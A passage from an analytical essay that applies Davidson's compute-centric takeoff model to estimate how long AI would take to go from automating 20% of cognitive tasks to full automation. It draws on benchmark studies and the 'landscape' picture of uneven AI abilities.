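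But AI would speed up research more directly than it would raise training budgets. According to the slides, AI could plausibly make research two to three times as fast. If progress in algorithms and hardware sped up by that much but spending kept growing at its measured 2.6x a year, effective compute would grow by 1.7 to 2.4 OOMs a year. Crossing 4 OOMs would then take 1.7 to 2.3 years, somewhat longer than the 1.5 years in the table. A crossing that short might also end before many of the chips designed with AI's help reached data centres.

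### Dating the 20% point

The length of the span depends on when AI is judged to have reached the starting point of 20% of cognitive tasks. If AI could do every cognitive task by the end of 2030, the span would be five years for someone who thinks AI reached 20% at the end of 2025, but less than three for someone who puts that date in early 2028.

| AI reaches 20% | What would have to be true | Full automation after a three-year span |
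|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | Firms could already have handed over work worth $10 trillion a year without checking the results | End of 2028 |
| End of 2026 | AI is nearly as good at work inside firms as at freelance projects, and there are enough chips to run it | End of 2029 |
| Early 2028 | AI can do about 6% of tasks at the end of 2026 and follows the model's curve from there | Early 2031 |

The best evidence for the earliest date comes from *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), which tested 41 language models on more than 6,000 tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. People with experience of each job rated the answers. Across all the models, 60% of answers were good enough to use without edits. About half were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. If text tasks like these accounted for a third of the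 world's pay for cognitive work, 60% of them would account for 20% of that pay.

However, the tasks weren't a random sample of work. GPT-4 had screened the catalogue and kept only tasks where it predicted language models would cut the time needed by at least 10%. Many tasks are only partly text-based, so an acceptable answer may leave part of the job undone. A 60% success rate also means two answers in five need more work, and an employer would have to pay someone to find them. Davidson's definition requires AI to replace the people doing the task, which is a much higher standard.

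The 20% point falls at the end of 2026 only if the highest estimates of what AI can do are right. Those estimates assume that results from the Remote Labor Index carry over to employees' work at a computer. Computing power is another obstacle to reaching the 20% point by then. If AI cost a quarter as much as the labour it replaced, doing 20% of the world's cognitive work would cost $2.5 trillion a year, about 14 times what customers were spending on generative AI in June 2026.

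A lack of computing power rarely delays automation in Davidson's simulations, but that result depends on the assumption that full automation requires a very large amount of training compute. If training the final system takes 1e36 FLOP, the world will have enough chips by then to run about 10 trillion copies of it. If training takes far less, AI might be able to perform 20% of tasks well before there is enough computing power to automate them.

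A starting date still in the future fits the evidence better. Hong and colleagues mention that Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, had earlier tried to automate his own job. AI failed every task, though Ho expected that to change by the end of the decade. On the model's curve with a gap of 4 OOMs, going from 6% to 20% of tasks takes 1.3 OOMs, or a little over a year at the measured speed, which gives early 2028. If AI could instead do 10% of tasks at the end of 2026, it would reach 20% in autumn 2027, or in mid-2028 if it could do only 3%.

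These dates could be too early, because the code makes the climb to 20% shorter than Davidson expects. Stretching the lower part of the curve to match his expectation moves the 20% point from early 2028 to mid-2029. A three-year span from that point would end in mid-2032.

All these dates are early by the 2023 model's standards. *Monte Carlo analysis*, a page of results on a development copy of the model's website, gives a median of early 2038 for 20% automation of the general economy, and only a tenth of simulations reach that level before late 2027. The median for 20% automation of AI research tasks is about a year and a half earlier. If AI reached 20% in research around the end of 2026, the same interval would put 20% automation of the general economy in mid-2028.

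Early dates also tend to go with short spans in these results. The dates for 20% and 100% automation are 1.9 years apart at the 10th percentile, five years apart at the median and 11.5 years apart at the 80th percentile. (These are differences between percentiles. The median span within individual simulations is 2.9 years.) Whether that pattern applies to the real world depends on why the 20% point comes early.

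### Why the record so far fits both narrow and wide gaps

On the 2023 model's automation curve, AI can do 6% of tasks when effective compute is below the full-automation requirement by 1.33 times the gap, counted in OOMs. An observation that AI has reached 6% therefore gives one equation with two unknowns:

log₁₀(requirement) = log₁₀(present effective compute) + 1.33 × gap

Crox estimated that the best systems in late 2024 had an effective compute of 1e27 FLOP. Two years of growth at 12x per year raises that to about 1.4e29 FLOP. The next table assumes that AI at this level can do 6% of tasks and that effective compute keeps growing at 12x per year without help from AI.

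| Gap | Full-automation requirement | AI reaches 20% | AI reaches 100% | Span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 OOMs | 7e31 FLOP | mid-2027 | spring 2029 | 1.9 years |
| 4 OOMs | 3e34 FLOP | early 2028 | late 2031 | 3.7 years |
| 6 OOMs | 1e37 FLOP | autumn 2028 | spring 2034 | 5.6 years |
| 8 OOMs | 6e39 FLOP | spring 2029 | autumn 2036 | 7.4 years |

Every row fits the evidence at the end of 2026 equally well. The dates for 20% automation differ by less than two years, while those for full automation differ by more than seven.

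AI progress from 2023 to 2026 does count against extreme combinations of gap and compute requirement. With a gap of 2 OOMs and a requirement of 1e36 FLOP, AI couldn't automate anything until effective compute was several thousand times its 2026 level. With a gap of 8 OOMs and a requirement of 1e32 FLOP, AI would have been able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks at 1e24 FLOP, less than GPT-4 used.

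Milder versions are harder to tell apart because neither effective compute nor the share of tasks AI can do is known precisely. Suppose effective compute is 1e30 and AI can do 3% of tasks. A gap of 3 OOMs then implies a requirement of about 2e34. If effective compute is instead 3e28 and AI can do 10% of tasks, a gap of 4.5 OOMs implies a requirement of about 9e33. The available measurements can't distinguish these two cases, but crossing the wider gap would take about a year and a half longer.

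With the requirement fixed, a wider gap lengthens the span but also brings full automation forward, because AI starts to help earlier. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* estimates that making the span two years shorter delays full automation by three years. The 20% point must therefore come five years later.

This trade-off holds only if nothing else changes. The critic who examined the model's code widened the gap to 7 OOMs, strengthened the bottlenecks in research, and stopped AI from making up for less training by thinking for longer. Full automation then came later, even with the same requirement. Whatever makes the last tasks hard to automate could easily weaken AI's help with research too.

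Davidson also expects the gap and the requirement to rise together. If the hardest tasks need training in which feedback takes months to arrive, that raises the total requirement and widens the gap between those tasks and the easy ones. Davidson's low, middle and high scenarios pair requirements of 1e33, 1e36 and 1e39 with gaps of 3, 4 and 6 OOMs. They reach full automation in 2038, 2044 and 2050, respectively.

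How fast the share rises could be more informative than its level. On the model's curve, at the measured speed, the share doubles from 6% to 12% in about three and a half months if the gap is 2 OOMs, seven months if it is 4 and fourteen months if it is 8. Two existing scores would imply very different gaps if they measured the share of all cognitive tasks, though neither does. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months, which would imply a gap of about 1.6 OOMs. Mertens and colleagues found that frontier models' success on 90-minute tasks rose from 60% to 70% in 15 months, which would imply a gap of about 12 OOMs.

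Even a perfect measurement would help only if the tasks below 20% provided information about those above it. They do in the original code, but in the critic's corrected version the lower thresholds depend only on the 20% point, so nothing that happens before AI reaches 20% helps estimate the size of the gap.

### What uneven abilities imply for the gap

In November 2026, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The same month, Hong reported that none of six leading models met Epoch AI's staff standard on any of its ordinary work tasks. If AI can prove the Riemann hypothesis but can't do office work unsupervised, the easiest and hardest tasks for AI may be very far apart.

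*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* suggests picturing intellectual work as a landscape. The area of each region is the size of the market for that work, and its height is how hard the work is for AI compared with people who do it for a living. As effective compute grows, the water level rises and covers more of the land. The gap is the difference in height between the water level that covers 20% of the land and the highest peak.

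The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is good evidence that work at the limit of human ability can be within AI's reach, but it barely changes the share of paid work AI can do, since hardly anyone is paid to prove such things. The failures at Epoch AI show which tasks AI still can't do, but not how far it is from doing them. AI would fail today both at a task it will master in three months and at one that needs another 8 OOMs.

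The tasks that AI can't yet do may be much harder than those it can. The reviewer points out that different sources of difficulty can add up. If the hardest language tasks need 4 OOMs more compute than the easiest, and learning by trial and error requires another 4, the easiest language task and the hardest trial-and-error task could be more than 8 OOMs apart. This gap matters only if people earn money from tasks at both ends.

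Davidson estimates that machines and other methods may have taken over more than 80% of the cognitive tasks people did in 1700, when most people worked in agriculture. None of those methods came close to doing the rest. AI could similarly pass 20% without being close to doing the remaining tasks, by using strengths such as a vast memory and constant attention on tasks that have plenty of training data and where mistakes do little harm.

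Differences in how easily results can be checked could create a similar divide. Redwood Research sorts software tasks into three groups: those whose results are easy and cheap to check, those that developers can check during training but AI can't easily check while working, and those that are hard for anyone to check. Easy checking helps in training and also lets AI correct its own mistakes as it works. Tasks that are hard to check at both stages could take much longer to automate.

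The opposing argument is that many failures may have the same cause. Mollick's *The Shape of AI* borrows the term "reverse salient" from Thomas Hughes, a historian of electrical systems, for a single problem that holds back a whole system. Once engineers solve it, the system can advance quickly. Suppose AI succeeds 95% of the time at four of a task's five steps but only 30% of the time at the fifth. It completes the whole task 24% of the time. Raising the weak step to 95% brings the total to 77%, and would also raise the success rate on every other task that depends on that step.

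A fast takeoff could also make abilities seem to arrive together, because businesses normally take decades to reorganise work around a machine that does part of a job. If AI goes from partial to full automation in a few years, they won't have time to use partial automation, so the 20% point would come later and closer to full automation.

The worker ratings collected by Mertens and colleagues give this argument some support. Making a task ten times as long lowered the odds of success only slightly, from 60% to about 53%. The length of task that models could do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months. Going from five minutes to 24 hours takes about eight doublings, so day-long tasks would reach any given success rate less than two years after five-minute ones. If firms stopped checking AI's work once it reached some fixed level of reliability, text tasks of very different lengths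 would become automatable at nearly the same time.

That level might still be years away. The failure rate was halving every 2.2 to 2.8 years, and at that pace it would fall from 30% in the third quarter of 2025 to 5% in 2031 or 2032. Mertens and colleagues conclude that improvement will be broad and gradual enough for governments to prepare. But steady improvement can lead to sudden automation if many tasks cross the same threshold together.

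Their evidence doesn't cover the tasks that are hardest for AI, because they left out tasks that didn't suit language models. Mollick finds that the latest models' weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer mainly simple errors. Wiblin counts the difference between clean tasks and messy real-world work among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting advanced AI. Some of the best attempts to measure this difference are odd experiments in which AI runs a simulated vending machine, organises live events, or manages the staff and paperwork of a real café.

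*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring AI's abilities as a profile instead of a single score. A profile would be more useful than a more precise estimate of the share of tasks AI can do, because two AIs that can each do 10% of tasks could be very different distances from full automation. The gap could be narrow if most of the remaining failures came from one weakness, such as an inability to check work that has no clear right answer, but it would probably be wide if each kind of work needed its own data and months of feedback.
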